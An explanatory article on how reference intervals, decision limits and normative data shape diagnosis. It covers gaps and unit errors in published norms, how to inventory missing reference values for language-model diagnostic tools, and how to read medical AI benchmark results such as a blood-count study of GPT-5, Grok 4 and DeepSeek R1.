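# Using language models for diagnosis when reference values are missing

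## What reference values do in a diagnosis

Clinicians interpret a patient's measurement by comparing it with reference values. Without them, a haemoglobin of 118 grams per litre or a score of 75 on a memory test has no diagnostic meaning. The term covers reference intervals, which describe the spread of results in healthy people, and decision limits, which are cut-offs beyond which a doctor should diagnose, treat or test further. It also covers normative data, which are measurements from a healthy comparison group, usually broken down by age, sex or other factors.

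Laboratories normally supply reference values with the result. In Croatia, the national recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* require every result to appear next to a reference interval or decision limit for the patient's age and sex, and require a comment on the report if neither exists. Patients and clinicians now also enter results into large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and may leave out the reference values.

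### How a laboratory makes a reference interval

A reference interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of results from a defined healthy group, measured by a stated method. The idea dates from the late 1960s. Before then, each laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely chosen set of people (Timbrell, 2024, *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*).

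To set reference limits, the laboratory recruits at least 120 people without discernible disease, often blood donors, and tests them all by the same method. The limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results, which enclose the middle 95%. If the results follow a bell curve, the mean plus or minus about two standard deviations gives nearly the same limits.

With 120 people, each discarded tail contains three of them. A limit used to classify thousands of patients therefore depends on a handful of people, and a different 120 would have produced a slightly different limit. *Are my Laboratory Results Normal?* (Ceriotti and Henny, 2008) describes the practical consequence as a "grey zone" on both sides of each limit, where a result is hard to classify.

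Many laboratories do not recruit 120 people to set their own reference intervals, because they would need that many for every relevant age, sex and ethnic group. *Interpretating Normal Values and Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests* (Doles, Mon and colleagues, 2025) calls this "essentially impractical". Instead, these laboratories borrow intervals from textbooks, older standards and equipment manufacturers. A laboratory can check a borrowed interval by testing 20 healthy people, accepting it if no more than two results fall outside and rejecting it if five or more do.

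No theory singles out 95% as the right share, and the choice has a cost: one healthy person in 20 falls outside the interval on any given test. Over a panel of tests this adds up. The chance that a healthy person gets through 20 independent tests without a flag is 0.95^20, or 0.358, so the chance of at least one abnormal flag is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.642, about 64%.

Timbrell notes that treating the tests as independent is a simplification. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) rise and fall together, so false flags tend to cluster in the same people, and the figure for a real panel is probably somewhat lower. The average is still one false flag per healthy person.

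Wider intervals would produce fewer false flags. Timbrell discusses a proposal to use the 99.9th percentile, which would cut the chance of a false result over ten tests from 40% to 1% but miss more sick people. Even with current intervals, a result inside the interval can mislead. Liver failure lowers blood urea and kidney failure raises it, so a patient with both may have a urea result that looks normal.

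### The standard score

An interval sorts results into inside and outside. The standard score, or z-score, gives the distance from the healthy average:

z = (result − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the healthy comparison group, so the same test score can give a different z-score when that group changes. Suppose healthy people average 100 on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 15. A patient who scores 75 has a z-score of (75 − 100) / 15 = −1.67, and on a bell curve only about 5% of healthy people score that low. Now suppose healthy people of this patient's age average 85, with the same standard deviation. Compared with them, the patient has a z-score of −0.67, and about a quarter of them score that low.

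Clinicians can also compare a result with the patient's own past results. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 2 billion measurements from more than 1.6 million people and found that many blood values stay close to a personal set point. The further a result lay from the patient's own average, the higher the mortality. But intervals built only from a patient's own history flagged too many results as abnormal. In the outpatient group they flagged 47%, compared with 30% for ordinary population intervals, and their flags had almost no relation to who later died. Personal history is useful, but it does not remove the need for a healthy group to compare with.

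### Decision limits

A decision limit is a cut-off chosen because acting on it changes outcomes or because it separates the sick from the well. It is often not at the edge of the healthy range.

Fasting glucose is the clearest case. Ceriotti and Henny give an adult reference interval of 70 to 115 mg/dL, while the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 and diabetes as 126 or more. A result of 110 is therefore within the reference interval but also in the prediabetic range. The opposite can happen with haemoglobin. For men, Ceriotti and Henny list a reference interval of 14.0 to 17.5 g/dL, a limit for anaemia of 13.0 and a limit for blood transfusion of 7.0. A man at 13.5 is below the reference interval but not anaemic, and he is well above the transfusion limit.

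Decision limits also come with conditions, so the number 126 alone is only part of the rule for diagnosing diabetes. The diabetes figures apply to people who are not pregnant, and the diagnosis needs two abnormal results unless the patient's blood sugar is unmistakably high.

In practice, a cut-off can combine the two ideas. The World Health Organization (WHO) based its haemoglobin cut-offs for anaemia on percentiles, but also considered what people would do with them. WHO would have preferred to define anaemia by its effects on health. According to its *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024), the evidence did not allow this for every age group and stage of pregnancy, so WHO used the 5th percentile of healthy people instead. It chose the 5th percentile over the 2.5th because the higher cut-off identifies more people with an underlying condition,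 and it accepted that 5% of healthy people would get a false diagnosis. Some data pointed to a cut-off of 135 g/L for men, but WHO kept 130, partly because it was concerned about the consequences of a change, such as programmes giving men iron.

### What moving a cut-off does

Three measures describe how well a cut-off works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a patient with an abnormal result wants to know.

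An invented example shows the trade-off between them. Suppose the memory test screens for a disease that 10% of the people tested have. Healthy people score 100 on average and patients score 75. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. A score below the cut-off is abnormal. Of 1,000 people tested, 100 are patients and 900 are healthy.

| | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 80 |
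|---|---|---|
| Patients found (sensitivity) | 37 of 100 (37%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Patients missed | 63 | 37 |
| Healthy people flagged | 20 of 900 | 82 of 900 |
| Specificity | 98% | 91% |
| Positive predictive value | 37 of 57 (about 64%) | 63 of 145 (about 43%) |

The cut-off of 70 is two standard deviations below the healthy average, almost exactly where the lower limit of a reference interval would fall. Using that limit as the diagnostic threshold would miss nearly two-thirds of the patients. Raising the cut-off to 80 finds 26 more patients but also wrongly flags 62 more healthy people.

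The right cut-off depends on the next step. If that is a cheap and harmless second test, 80 looks better, but if it is an invasive procedure, there is a good case for 70. A clinic that has settled on one cut-off but uses a tool that silently applies the other will miss different patients and frighten different healthy people, even though the test and the population are the same.

Predictive value also depends on how common the disease is, so the figures hold only for the group that produced them, as Kallner (2017) stresses in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*. If the cut-off stays at 80 but 2% of the people tested have the disease, as might happen in general screening, the predictive value falls from 43% to about 12%. In a specialist clinic where half the people tested have the disease, it rises to about 87%. This idealised example assumes that sensitivity and specificity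 are the same in all three settings.

### Why one interval does not fit everyone

WHO's cut-offs for anaemia show how much the interpretation of a result depends on the patient. The five people below all have a haemoglobin level of 118 g/L, and the first four live near sea level.

| Patient | Anaemia if below (g/L) | Reading of 118 g/L |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 3 | 110 | No anaemia |
| Woman in the second trimester of pregnancy | 105 | No anaemia |
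| Woman, not pregnant | 120 | Mild anaemia |
| Man | 130 | Mild anaemia |
| Woman, not pregnant, living at 2,700 metres | 138 | Moderate anaemia |

The differences have physical causes. In pregnancy the body retains water and plasma volume rises, which dilutes the blood and lowers haemoglobin and albumin. At altitude the body makes more haemoglobin to compensate for thin air, so WHO adds 18 g/L to the anaemia cut-off for people living between 2,500 and 2,999 metres. Sex hormones affect haemoglobin, creatinine and cholesterol.

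A test result that is normal at one age can be a sign of disease at another. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, and a young boy has far less muscle than a man. According to Ceriotti and Henny, 0.8 mg/dL can be an ordinary result in a man and a sign of impaired kidneys in a five-year-old. Doles and colleagues give an example from later in life, a blood test for abnormal antibody fragments that doctors use when looking for certain blood disorders. By ranges taken from blood donors, the result was abnormal in 36% of adults at a specialist hospital who had no evidence of such a disorder.

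*Lab-AI* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the entries for 122 tests in MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health site. The normal range depended on sex for 22 tests, on age for 16 and on pregnancy for 3, while 82 had a single range for everybody. These counts surely understate how often normal ranges differ biologically, because a factor was counted only where the site printed separate ranges. For example, a muscle enzyme whose entry mentions a slight difference between men and women was recorded as having no such factor. For some groups of patients, nobody has published separate normal ranges.

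A test result also depends on the instrument and method used to measure it. Doles and colleagues report that only three common measurements (cholesterol, creatinine and haemoglobin A1c) have been standardised internationally. Results for troponin I, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, still differ more than fourfold between methods. For ferritin, a marker of iron stores, Timbrell cites a comparison in which two manufacturers' instruments gave results that differed by 31% to 57% at the levels where doctors make decisions.

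A blood gas analyser in an emergency department typically reads haemoglobin 5 to 10 g/L higher than the main laboratory in the same hospital. That difference can be as large as the one between WHO's anaemia cut-offs for women and men. A reference interval therefore depends on the method as much as on the population, and the safest one to use is from the laboratory that ran the test.

### Language models, prompts and benchmarks

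A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it answers a question by generating a continuation. What it learns is stored as billions of numbers, so it contains no table of reference intervals that a laboratory could inspect or correct. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents retrieved by other software. Internal knowledge is what the model can state from training alone. If a prompt gives a man's haemoglobin as 135 g/L but no cut-off, the model has to take one from internal knowledge, and published sources disagree. His result is above WHO's limit of 130 but below the 140 that Doles and colleagues give as the bottom of the normal range. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, used to score and compare models.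 If a benchmark question includes the reference interval, the model only has to compare the result with it. Otherwise, the model also has to produce the right interval for that patient and laboratory.

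## Finding out which reference values are missing, and why

Anyone who builds or approves a diagnostic tool should first list every measurement the tool will read and, beside each one, the reference values that fit the patient, the instrument and the place. Some measurements will have none, and the remedy depends on the reason. In most cases, the user left the values out, the available values describe other people or another device, the values exist but cannot go into the prompt, or nobody has collected them.

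### Values the user leaves out

When patients copy a laboratory result into a chatbot without its reference interval, the developer can easily fix this by adding required fields for the interval, the unit and the name of the laboratory.

Sometimes the range is easy to find and the missing item is a fact about the patient. *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2* (Purkayastha, Perumbilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of 2,280 people that classifies several measurements from each electrocardiogram. It rightly leaves the corrected QT interval unclassified. This interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, adjusted for heart rate. Its normal range differs between men and women, and the public version of the data leaves out sex. A language model given the same electrocardiogram would have to ask for the patient's sex or pick a range without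 saying so.

### Values for other people, devices or conditions

The same registry also flags heart rates outside 60 to 100 beats per minute, which is the range for a person at rest, but the readings come from a wristband that people wear all day. Purkayastha and colleagues warn against treating these flags as clinical findings. They set no hourly flag for fine particles in indoor air because the guideline values are 24-hour averages.

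A mismatched population is harder to spot, since a limit from the wrong country looks just like one from the right country. Nerve conduction studies are a good example, partly because a randomized trial has already tested the use of language models with nerve test reports. A technician stimulates a nerve through the skin and records the response further along. Slow conduction suggests damage to the nerve's insulating sheath, and a small response suggests that the nerve has lost fibres. Age, sex, height and limb temperature all affect the results.

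Mande, Mbuyamba and colleagues (2026), in *Electroneurographic profiles of peripheral neuropathy in diabetic patients in Lubumbashi*, tested 25 people with type 2 diabetes and 26 without it in the Democratic Republic of Congo. There are no Congolese norms, so they used limits from the maker of their device, which follow European standards. Under these limits, the motor fibres of the median nerve, which runs down the forearm to the hand, should conduct faster than 50 metres per second (m/s), so a reading of 48 m/s counts as abnormal.

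Now compare the same reading with norms from Bangladesh. Alam, Siddik and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Normative Reference Values for Nerve Conduction Studies Using Electrophysiological Parameters*, recruited 258 healthy volunteers in Dhaka and tested this nerve in the left arm of 173 of them. The average was 59.67 m/s, with a standard deviation of 6.64. If the values follow a bell curve, the lower end of the middle 95% is

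59.67 − 1.96 × 6.64 = 46.7 m/s,

and 48 is normal.

That result is fragile, however. In the right arm the average was almost the same, 59.45, but the standard deviation was only 4.88, which puts the lower limit at 49.9 and makes 48 abnormal again. Alam and colleagues also publish the 5th percentile as a limit, at 52 m/s. A 5th percentile is higher than a 2.5th, but that explains only part of the difference, because a bell curve with the left-arm figures would have its 5th percentile at 48.7. The values evidently do not follow a bell curve, and a few very fast readings may have inflated the standard deviation. Calculating the lower limit from the mean and standard deviation also gives 45.2 for women and 49.8 for men, even though the women's nerves were slightly faster on average.

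A US task force had already warned about this shortcut in *Electrodiagnostic Reference Values for Upper and Lower Limb NCS in Adult Populations* (Chen, Andary and colleagues, 2016). It noted that many studies calculate cut-offs from the mean and standard deviation although nerve measurements do not follow a bell curve, and that percentiles would be better. A 2020 chart from AANEM, the US professional association for this kind of testing, uses the 3rd percentile and gives separate limits by age and sex.

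| Source of the limit | Lower limit (m/s) | Reading of 48 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| European limit from the device maker | 50 | Abnormal |
| Bangladesh, left arm, from mean and standard deviation | 46.7 | Normal |
| Bangladesh, right arm, from mean and standard deviation | 49.9 | Abnormal |
| Bangladesh, 5th percentile | 52 | Abnormal |
| US men aged 40 to 79, 3rd percentile | 47 | Normal |
| US women aged 40 to 79, 3rd percentile | 51 | Abnormal |

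None of these limits comes from Congo, and a user can get either answer depending on which one they choose. The US values also come from studies by a single research group, which tested people from one region. Chen and colleagues selected these studies after screening more than 7,500 articles on 11 nerves and finding 401 with more than 100 healthy subjects. They chose one study as the source of reference values for each of ten nerves and found none good enough for the eleventh.

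Results from people without diabetes in Lubumbashi give some idea of how well the European limits fit there. The fit looks reasonable for velocity, since at least three-quarters of these people were above 50 m/s in the right arm. It seems worse for distal latency, the delay between a stimulus at the wrist and the response in the hand. The European limit for the median nerve is 3.7 milliseconds, but the typical person without diabetes had a latency of 4.21 in the right arm, and at least three-quarters exceeded the limit. At least three-quarters would have passed under the AANEM limit of 4.5. The choice of limit doesn't explain everything, though, because the typical latency in the ulnar nerve, which serves the little-finger side of the hand, was 4.24, above both the European limit of 3.2 and the US limit of 3.7.

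Mande and colleagues report abnormalities in 46% of the people without diabetes. They suggest that heavy metals from local mining may have damaged the nerves, though they did not measure metals, and they also list alcohol, poor nutrition, infections and medicines as possible causes. They acknowledge that the lack of Congolese norms makes the results hard to interpret. Real nerve damage and an unsuitable limit would both produce abnormal results. These 26 people also cannot serve as a healthy reference group, because they had come to the clinics for other complaints and 12 of them had scores that suggested nerve pain.

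When the only values come from another population, a tool can still use them if it shows their source beside every classification. The clinic can also test the borrowed limit on about 20 healthy local people, as laboratories do with borrowed intervals. It also has to use the same technique as the source, because latency depends on the distance between the electrodes. That distance is 8 cm in both the US and the Bangladeshi protocols, but it is missing from the table of European limits in the Lubumbashi study.

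### How a unit error enters

Velocity is easy to compare because everyone reports it in metres per second. Amplitude, the size of the response, is less safe to compare. Alam and colleagues give the average motor amplitude of the left median nerve as 18.05 microvolts (μV), both in the abstract and in the tables. The European limit for the same response is 6 millivolts (mV). One millivolt is 1,000 microvolts, so by these figures the average healthy volunteer's response is 0.018 mV, less than 1/300 of the limit, which would suggest an almost complete loss of working fibres.

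The unit is almost certainly wrong. AANEM gives motor amplitudes in millivolts, and *Nerve Conduction Study in Healthy Elderly Subjects in Central India* reports averages of about 11 to 13 mV for this nerve. Sensory responses are much smaller and are measured in microvolts, so somebody probably copied the sensory unit into the motor results.

Suppose a developer pastes the Bangladeshi average, 18 μV, into a prompt unchanged, and a patient's report gives 9 mV. A model that converts the units correctly gets 9,000 μV, about 500 times the average, while one that ignores them compares 9 with 18 and reaches a sensible answer by luck. A mistake with the lower limit is more dangerous. It is 6.4 in the Bangladeshi data, and if the developer assumes that this is also in microvolts, the software stores it as 0.0064 mV and practically every patient passes, including those with severe nerve damage.

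Comparing each new set of values with a second source before loading it will catch most errors of this kind. A difference of several hundredfold nearly always means a wrong unit. Smaller discrepancies have to be checked with the researchers who published the values. For example, even in millivolts, the Bangladeshi limit of 6.4 is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, whereas the 5th percentile of a bell curve is only 1.6 below it.

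Reference values can also be mislabeled. Alam and colleagues list values of 52, 51 and 53 m/s for Chinese, Indian and Malay groups in an earlier study beside their own average velocities, but elsewhere they give 52 as that study's lower limit. The same number is unlikely to be both the average and the lower limit, so one of the labels is probably wrong. If 52 is the lower limit, a developer who loaded it as an average would set the lower limit far too low.

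### Values that cannot go into the prompt

Publishers of commercial psychological tests usually sell the norms with the test and restrict copying, so a developer needs permission to paste the tables into a prompt. A clinician who owns the test can still look up the patient's standard score or percentile and enter it along with the edition of the norms.

In other cases the values are free but sit in separate software. Fuentes Mendoza, Olabarrieta-Landa and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Pediatric Cognitive Health*, produced Colombian norms for two tests. In one, the child copies a complex drawing and later redraws it from memory. In the other, a short version of the Token Test, the child follows spoken instructions such as touching a yellow token. Clinicians get the norms through an online calculator, which works in three steps. It converts the child's score on each item into an estimate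 of ability. It then predicts the ability expected for a child of that age whose parents had that many years of schooling. Finally it turns the difference into a percentile:

percentile = 100 × Φ((estimated ability − expected ability) / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the prediction error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The calculation again uses a standard score, but with a personal prediction in place of the group average. Two children with the same total score can get different percentiles, because the items differ in difficulty and the children may have failed different ones. A table of averages pasted into the prompt would not capture these differences. The practical remedy is to run the calculator and give the model the percentile, or to connect the tool to the calculator directly.

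The calculator also needs the parents' schooling, which few users would think to mention. Children of more educated parents scored higher on both tests, so a model that ignores schooling may mistake an ordinary result for an impairment.

Fuentes Mendoza and colleagues collected the data for the norms in 2017 from 668 healthy children aged 6 to 17 in four cities. They included no children from rural or indigenous communities. The Token Test was most precise for children far below average ability, so its norms can help identify a comprehension problem but are of little use for distinguishing among able children.

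### Values nobody has collected

Speech therapists sometimes ask a child to repeat made-up words, because children with developmental language disorder find this difficult. Most such tests use words that sound like those of one language, which puts children who know little of that language at a disadvantage. The Crosslinguistic Nonword Repetition Test avoids this by using simple syllables that suit many languages, but it has no norms for individual languages or across them.

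In *Uptake and Evaluation of a Crosslinguistic Nonword Repetition Test*, the test's developers, Polišenská and Chiat (2026), surveyed people who had requested the materials. They invited 156 people, and 109 of them, from 36 countries, replied. Of the 103 coded comments, 13 asked for norms. One therapist wrote that the test "would be much more valuable with norm/criterion scores". But the lack of norms had not stopped most respondents from using the test. Only 5 of the 31 who had never used it gave the lack of norms as a reason, and 69 of the 75 users who answered the question said that it had made a useful contribution. These figures are probably biased in the test's favour, since everyone surveyed had asked for it.

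Age-based cut-offs for risk of language disorder, based on data from 18 research teams in 15 countries, can partly substitute for the missing reference values. A cut-off can show that a child needs further assessment, but not how far the child is from average. The test also has only 16 items, and Polišenská and Chiat point out that doubt about one or two of them can change the decision. A tool can report the raw score and the risk cut-off, but any percentile a language model gives for this test is made up.

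### Building new norms

Norms are slow to collect and often come from small groups. Standard handwriting tests have norms for the finished text, including its legibility and the speed of writing, but not for the movements that produce it. In *Profiling Handwriting-Process Deviations in Developmental Dysgraphia*, Mun and El-Yacoubi (2026) used digital tablet recordings to build norms for these movements. Their sample included 257 Czech children aged 8 to 12, of whom 147 had dysgraphia, a lasting difficulty in learning to write. They calculated the norms from only the other 110, because including children with dysgraphia would have widened the normal range and hidden the differences they wanted to measure.

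The software compares each child with the typical children on 12 aspects of writing, after adjusting for age and sex. The two groups differed on five of them, including the size of the writing and the time the pen spent in the air, but not on writing speed. Eight of the 110 typical children also had an extreme score on at least one aspect. The reference group contains only 30 girls. All its members wrote on the same model of tablet and come from one country, so for a child in another country these norms would again be borrowed values.

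Radiologists cannot scan thousands of healthy volunteers by computed tomography (CT), because the scans involve radiation. Wachinger, Renger and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-body CT attenuation and volume charts from routine clinical scans*, instead used scans of hospital patients and tried to exclude diseased organs from the data. They started with 351,915 scans and measured the size and density of 106 structures, such as the liver and individual vertebrae. Five language models then read the radiologists' reports and listed every structure that a report described as abnormal. A further check of the sentences quoted from the reports resolved disagreements between the models. Removing the abnormal structures and faulty measurements left 276,132 scans from 177,014 people.

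The final filter caught about 92% of the abnormal structures that one researcher had labeled by hand in 457 reports. The rest stayed in the reference group, along with any disease the radiologist had not mentioned. Filtering still made the charts more useful. With unfiltered charts, a patient with mosaic attenuation (patchy density in the lungs) had a 79% chance of a higher density score than a patient without it. Filtering raised that chance to 87% for the same patients.

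The charts cover adults only. About 83% of the original scans came from one hospital system in Munich, and Wachinger and colleagues could not adjust for ethnicity, height or weight. The density charts account for the scanner's manufacturer, its voltage and the use of contrast dye, so a model needs those details or a percentile from the online charts.

A clinic can apply the same idea to its own archive. One method is to sort all past results from lowest to highest, treat the flat middle stretch where most values cluster as normal, and calculate limits from it. Dunker, Szczepanski and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing historical data to derive reference limits*, tried this on nerve tests from 6,922 Norwegian patients and compared the limits with traditional ones from 643 controls. The archive limits flagged 30% more readings in children and 14% more in adults. This is expected because cutting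 off both ends of the data shrinks the standard deviation. When the researchers widened the archive limits from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations, those limits flagged 6% fewer readings in children and 23% fewer in adults than the traditional ones.

The method suits a clinic with a large archive and mostly normal results. It would be riskier in Lubumbashi, where nerve testing is uncommon. If mining has damaged many people's nerves there, the flat middle stretch would include results from damaged nerves, and those results would fall within the normal limits.

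### An inventory to copy

The table below applies the inventory to the examples above. Readers can keep the columns and replace the rows with their own cases. Recording the date of the norms and who checked the units also helps.

| Measurement and unit | Details needed to choose the values | Best values available | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin, g/L | Age, sex, pregnancy, altitude, laboratory | Interval on the laboratory report | User leaves it out | Make the interval a required field |
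| Corrected QT interval, milliseconds | Sex | Published ranges for men and women | User leaves out the patient's sex | Ask for it, or leave the result unclassified |
| Median motor velocity in Lubumbashi, m/s | Age, sex, limb temperature | European limits from the device maker | Other population | Name the source and test the limit on healthy local people |
| Median motor latency in Lubumbashi, milliseconds | Age, sex, limb temperature, electrode distance | European limits, which most local people without diabetes exceed | Other population, perhaps another technique | Do not classify until a local check supports the limit |
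| Median motor amplitude in Dhaka, mV | Age, sex, way of measuring the response | Norms from Alam and colleagues | Wrong unit in the source | Confirm the unit and the limit with the authors |
| Token Test in a Colombian child | Age, parents' schooling, score on each item | Calculator from Fuentes Mendoza and colleagues | Cannot go into the prompt | Run the calculator and enter the percentile |
| Liver density on CT, Hounsfield units | Age, sex, contrast dye, scanner maker, voltage | Charts from Wachinger and colleagues | Cannot go into the prompt | Enter the percentile from the charts |
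| Handwriting movements in a child outside Czechia | Age, sex, tablet, writing task | Norms from Mun and El-Yacoubi | Other population | Use for research until local norms exist |
| Crosslinguistic nonword repetition, score out of 16 | Age, scoring rules | Cut-offs for risk, by age | Nobody has collected norms | Report the score and the cut-off, without a percentile |

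## Reading a benchmark score for what the test supplied

In a 2026 study of blood counts, GPT-5 named the right disease for 93 of 100 patients. Before a hospital relies on that figure, it should find out how much help the model had, because the hospital's own users may supply less. The hospital can identify most of that help by asking which cases the researchers left out, what the prompt contained, who had already interpreted the data, how the graders scored the answers, and which version of the model was tested.

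*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Yang, 2026) compared the three language models on complete blood counts from a university hospital in Hangzhou, China. These tests measure haemoglobin and count red cells, white cells and platelets.

### Which cases the researchers left out

Yang started with 449 patients on a first visit for a blood disease, kept the 220 whose blood counts showed a characteristic abnormal pattern, and randomly sampled 100 of those within disease categories. The test therefore excluded patients with normal or only subtly abnormal counts, which can occur in early lymphoma.

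The 93% therefore applies to about half of the original patients. If GPT-5 had failed on all the others, it would have been right in about 205 of 449 cases, or 46%. It would probably have done better, since the prompts also described the patient's complaint, but the study doesn't show how much better.

The excluded patients are also the ones for whom reference intervals matter most. A platelet count far below every published limit is abnormal whichever interval the model uses, but a borderline result can be normal under one interval and abnormal under another.

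All 100 patients were ill, so the study cannot measure specificity. A model that diagnosed a blood disease in every healthy person would have lost no points. The sample also included 23 patients with immune thrombocytopenia, in which the immune system destroys platelets, and only four with iron deficiency anaemia, although family doctors see iron deficiency far more often. The youngest patient was 23, so the results don't cover children.

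Public benchmarks have similar gaps. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied directly from a medical record in 0.6%. Only 6.4% concerned children and 4.6% people over 65. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence of how well models answer such questions, though Rajkomar and colleagues point out that the small shares don't prove models do worse on them. They recommend that benchmark designers publish what their questions contain, much as clinical trial reports describe their participants.

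### What the prompt contained

Each of Yang's prompts included basic facts about the patient, the main complaint and the physical examination findings. It also included every blood count value with its reference interval, the analyzer's alert messages, and the disease the doctor initially suspected. The instructions told the model to answer as an experienced laboratory expert in at most 500 words, name one to three likely diagnoses, and leave out disclaimers. These instructions make answers easier to score but discourage the model from abstaining, so the study provides little evidence about whether a model would have withheld a diagnosis when it lacked information.

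Yang never removed the reference intervals, so the study does not show how much accuracy would fall without them. The loss might be small for these patients, because their counts were conspicuously abnormal and the models almost certainly learned ordinary adult ranges in training. It could be larger for the excluded patients. Even with the intervals supplied, DeepSeek R1 misread one interval's threshold.

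In a cruder experiment, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, sorted the information in 469 written cases into six categories, including laboratory results. They then hid one whole category at a time from Llama 3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights.

| Hidden category | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Laboratory findings | −19.8 |
| Imaging results | −16.6 |
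| Symptoms | −7.2 |
| Physical examination | −7.1 |

The 19.8-point drop is the effect of removing the numbers and any intervals together. A model that still has the number can interpret it using internal knowledge, so removing only the interval should usually lower the score less. In a particular case, though, it can do more harm than removing both, because the model may compare the result with the wrong range and take it as evidence against the disease, which can't happen if the result is missing. The cases were also selected for their detail. For example, 170 of 400 picture-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* met the criteria.

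Wong and colleagues ran this experiment to justify a program, also called MedClarify, that asks for missing information. The program lists candidate diagnoses with a probability for each and measures its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each diagnosis. Four equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 2 bits. A question whose answer rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so its information gain is 1 bit. MedClarify estimates the gain from several possible questions and asks the one with the highest gain. It also adjusts the formula so that similar diseases, such as two kinds of pneumonia, add less uncertainty than unrelated ones.

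When laboratory findings were hidden from the journal cases, this questioning raised accuracy by 11.5 points over an immediate answer. Asking questions without the entropy calculation raised it by less than 2 points. However, the "patient" was another language model with access to the case record, and it gave clear answers. A real patient may not have the laboratory report to hand, and cannot supply a result that was never measured.

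### Who had already interpreted the data

The doctor's initial suspicion is itself a diagnosis. To see how much the models relied on it, Yang repeated the task without it but kept the rest of the patient's information.

| Model | Agreed with the doctor's suspicion | Agreed with the final diagnosis, suspicion supplied | Agreed with the final diagnosis, suspicion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 93% | 79% |
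| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 92% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 89% | 72% |

Accuracy fell by 14 to 17 points, far more than chance would explain. From the same table, we can estimate that the doctors' first suspicion was right in 85 to 88 of the 100 cases. Grok 4's answer matched the suspicion in 96 cases and the final diagnosis in 89, so it must have matched both in at least 96 + 89 − 100 = 85 cases, and in those the suspicion was right. DeepSeek R1's answer matched the final diagnosis in 92 cases but the suspicion in only 80, so the suspicion differed from the final diagnosis in at least 12.

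A program that only repeated the suspicion would have scored 85% to 88%. GPT-5 scored 5 to 8 points above that when it was given the suspicion, but all three models did worse than the doctors without it. The 85% to 88% estimate treats diagnoses as either the same or different. Some of the suspicions counted as wrong were probably just vague, such as a low platelet count with no cause named.

The models also differed in how closely they followed the doctor. Grok 4 departed from the doctor's suspected diagnosis only four times, so it corrected at most four of the 12 or more that differed from the final diagnosis. DeepSeek R1 corrected at least 12. A hospital that wants a second opinion should ask for accuracy in cases where the first opinion was wrong, since a model can raise its overall accuracy by agreeing with the doctor.

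Even the lower scores reflect some interpretation that the model did not do, because the prompt still included the analyzer's alerts, which flag suspicious results.

Other benchmarks include the diagnosis in the question. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, built from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. The model receives the patient's diagnoses and history and chooses the missing medicines, or the right procedures, from eight options. GPT-5 had the best average accuracy, at 64%. Because the model is given the diagnoses, the score is weak evidence of how well it can diagnose from measurements.

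### How the graders scored the answers

Four laboratory physicians rated the blood count answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated DeepSeek R1 highest for accuracy, clarity and three other qualities, but GPT-5 matched one more final diagnosis, so either model could rank first depending on the measure. The physicians all worked for the same hospital group and had no answer key for individual cases, so some ratings relied on personal judgment. Graders also need the reference values, which they do not always have in published tests.

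Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can change the score by a lot. Ren and colleagues tested this on 500 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors wrote the scoring criteria. They had two other models grade the same set of answers from one small model. GPT-4.1 scored the answers 0.247, and GPT-4.1-mini scored them 0.420.

Scoring rules also make a striking recent result on laboratory reports harder to interpret. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on Med Evidence Bench, a three-level Chinese-language test they introduced in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*.

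| Level | What the model receives | Items | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenario | A stated clinical question and only the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory scenario | A complete laboratory report and some background, with no stated problem | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

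The score is the share of available points that a model earns, with one severe rule:

score = points from answers without a safety-critical error / points available in all items

An answer that earns 8 of 10 points but also misuses an important threshold counts as 0 of 10.

This comparison cannot establish that models can recall the guidelines but cannot apply them to patients, though that may well be true. At the guideline level, a model gets full credit for choosing the right option. In the real scenarios, it writes a free answer and earns points only for statements on a list drawn up by physicians. Zhao and colleagues warn that the levels differ in format, scoring and the information supplied. One system, the medical search tool OpenEvidence, even scored higher on real reports (0.447) than on standardized scenarios (0.363).

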